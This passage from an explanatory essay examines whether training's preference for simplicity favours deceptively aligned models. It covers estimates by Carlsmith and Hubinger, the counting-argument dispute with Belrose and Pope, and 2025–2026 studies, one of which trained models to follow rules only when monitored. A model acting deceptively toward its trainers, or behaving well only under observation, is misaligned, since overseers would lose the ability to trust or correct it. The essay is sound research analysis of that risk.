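Even this estimate is probably too high, because a deceptive model also needs a concept of honesty to predict what its trainers will reward. Both models therefore contain the concept, and the only difference is in the parameters needed to use it as a goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the intended goal takes about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

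To estimate how much computation the extra reasoning would take, Carlsmith imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence and spends ten of them working out that it should behave well. Those ten steps are 0.1% of its computation, whereas by his first estimate the simpler goal could save 0.0001% of its parameters. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal, but that both could easily be too small to matter.

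Both estimates depend on further assumptions. A step of reasoning may take many elementary operations, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted only 4,490 of those in sequence for Gemma 3 1B, so the extra reasoning could take up much more than 0.1% of the depth. But it could also run in parallel with other work. Alternatively, the model could store the conclusion and look it up, which would save time but use parameters. The reasoning itself may also need parameters, which would reduce the deceptive model's advantage in simplicity.

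The fraction of parameters matters only if training favours simple goals because they free up capacity. If training instead worked like drawing programs at random, each additional bit would halve a program's probability. A difference of 50 bits would then make the shorter program 2^50 (about 10^15) times as likely as the longer one, however large the model was. Hubinger, who measures the gap in this way, thinks that a gap of 10 bits, a factor of about 1,000, might be easy to overcome, but that one of 10,000 bits could require fundamentally different training methods. Carlsmith finds the explanation based on capacity more convincing, though he allows that training may also have a built-in preference for simple functions.

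Carlsmith also points out an odd consequence of the simplicity argument. If training selected the simplest possible long-term goal, regardless of how it got there, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen had never mattered in training. He doubts this and expects goals to be related to what was useful in training. But if usefulness in training makes a goal simpler to adopt, it should also make the intended goal simpler to adopt.

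### The dispute over counting arguments

The simplicity argument is closely related to a counting argument that far more goals lead to deceptive good behaviour than to sincere good behaviour, so training will probably produce a deceptive model. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise.

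Belrose and Pope give the example of a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions give the right answers on the training set. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly all the other problems. If training picked one at random, the network would fail on new problems, but real networks trained on this task do generalise. They conclude that one cannot infer how likely training is to find a given kind of solution from the number of such solutions.

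Hubinger answered that the calculation gives every function equal weight, when it should count the algorithms that compute each function. Suppose every program has 20 bits. A rule that fixes 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2^15 = 32,768 programs implement it. A rule that fixes 15 leaves 5 free, so only 32 programs do. If each program is equally likely, the simpler rule is about 1,000 times as likely, and by this count networks should usually find simple rules that generalise. In a later comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes likewise argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same preference.

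A co-author of the essay had a more basic objection to this defence. Hubinger's theory is about programs of different lengths, while training adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance. On this view, results about preferences for short programs, fast programs or small circuits do not apply to neural networks. Hubinger replied that the theory is easy to restrict to algorithms of a fixed size and that he usually does so. The co-author did not see how this could work and asked for an example.

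The 20-bit programs show that a preference for simplicity can arise even when every candidate has the same size. For a network, the equivalent claim would be that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights. In support, Hubinger cites work by Chris Mingard and others, who found that gradient descent was about as likely to find a given function as random weights that fit the training data were to produce it. A fixed architecture therefore does not by itself refute the argument. But the argument also requires deceptive solutions to take up more of the space of weights than the intended one does, and none of these writers measured that.

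Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. A network that has memorised its training data can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer, so training should favour it over a network that generalises. This parody is less convincing than the first, at least if simplicity means description length, because with enough data a list of stored answers is longer than a rule. A deceptive model would compute its good answers, so it would not need this extra length.

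Their strongest objection may be to the assumption that a goal is a separate part of the model, which training could replace while leaving the rest unchanged. They argue that training a whole network for a task is usually more efficient than building it from reusable modules, and that what we call a goal is often just a convenient description of many learned heuristics. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama are consistent with this view, although arithmetic is a poor test of whether models have goals. If the goal is spread throughout the model, replacing it with a simpler one would also require changing much of the rest, so we could not infer the difference between the two models from the length of their goals.

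*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares counting arguments to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it, and the post argues that the same is true of a random goal.

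One reader replied that almost any reasonable procedure would rarely produce the intended goals unless it had specific information built in. The author countered that most possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thinks they should carry less weight when their assumptions are less like real training.

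### The premises under five measures

Hubinger's argument holds only if deceptive models are simple by the same measure of simplicity that training favours. The table compares a deceptive model with one that has the intended goal.

| Measure | Simpler model | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Components or edges | Unknown | Whether the extra reasoning can reuse existing components |
| Depth | Probably the one with the intended goal | Whether the extra steps can run in parallel or be stored |
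| Description length | The deceptive one, if Hubinger's premises hold | How many bits it takes to use a known concept as a goal |
| Weight norm for a given output | Unknown | Which goal needs larger weights to have the same effect on the output |
| Effective width | Unknown | Whether the measure says anything about goals |

Description length is the only measure that clearly favours the deceptive model. But weight decay acts on the weight norm, and the theorem that most closely connects the weight norm to description length does not cover ordinary transformers. Networks are often biased towards simple features, as the experiments with joined digits and photographs showed. Researchers could examine those features separately, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how simple a goal is in a large model.

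In the fine-tuning experiments, the weights added to make a model give bad advice on every subject typically had a smaller norm than those added to make it give bad advice only on medical questions. A deceptive model would also have to behave differently in different situations, which could raise its norm for a similar reason. However, both solutions in those experiments were trained to give bad advice, and a deceptive model might use its general reasoning to distinguish situations, without a special detector.

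Belrose and Pope argue that two other known biases count against deception. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. This is a weaker obstacle for models that write out their intermediate steps, because each new token gives them another pass through the network. The second is that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a deceptive model might change its behaviour completely in response to a small cue. Training can overcome this preference when the data requires it. For example, GPT-2 small gives a different answer when a single name in the prompt changes. In deceptive alignment, the training data would not require such a change, so this bias could still favour the model with the intended goal.

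The argument also weakens if the intended goal is itself simple. Carlsmith notes a suggestion by Hubinger and others that predicting the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is partly why Hubinger is comparatively optimistic about language models' initial training on text. Later training to be helpful and honest has a more complicated aim, but by then the model already has concepts of helpfulness and honesty.

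### Arguments and evidence from 2025 and 2026

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a related argument without assuming deception. It uses singular learning theory, which connects how a model learns with the shape of the loss around its solutions. In this theory, training can settle on a simpler solution even when a more complex one has a lower loss. A model could therefore learn a simple approximation of the intended behaviour even though the intended behaviour fits the data better. This supports the first premise, that simplicity can affect the outcome. However, the approximation would make detectable errors on some of the data, whereas a deceptive model, by definition, would not.

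*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates the path to deceptive alignment as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and on how people use it. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current large language models are "pretty well aligned". His earlier argument was about models that understand their training thoroughly and pursue goals over long periods, so this does not refute it. A comment on that post argues that language models start from a benign state and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its actions, selects too weakly to move them far from it. If so, the simplest possible goal matters less than what the model has already learned.

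*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, October 2026) also suggests that a model's starting point matters. The researchers first trained a model to have certain goals and beliefs, which gave it a slight tendency to follow rules only when it was monitored. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded this behaviour exactly as much as always following the rules, and the tendency became much stronger. The same reinforcement learning mostly did not produce the tendency in a control model without the earlier training on goals. Since both behaviours earned the same reward, the difference between the models must have come largely from their earlier training. The result shows that training can strengthen a tendency that the reward does not favour, but it is not evidence that a preference for simplicity was the cause, because the researchers did not measure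 the simplicity of either solution or look for the circuits behind them.
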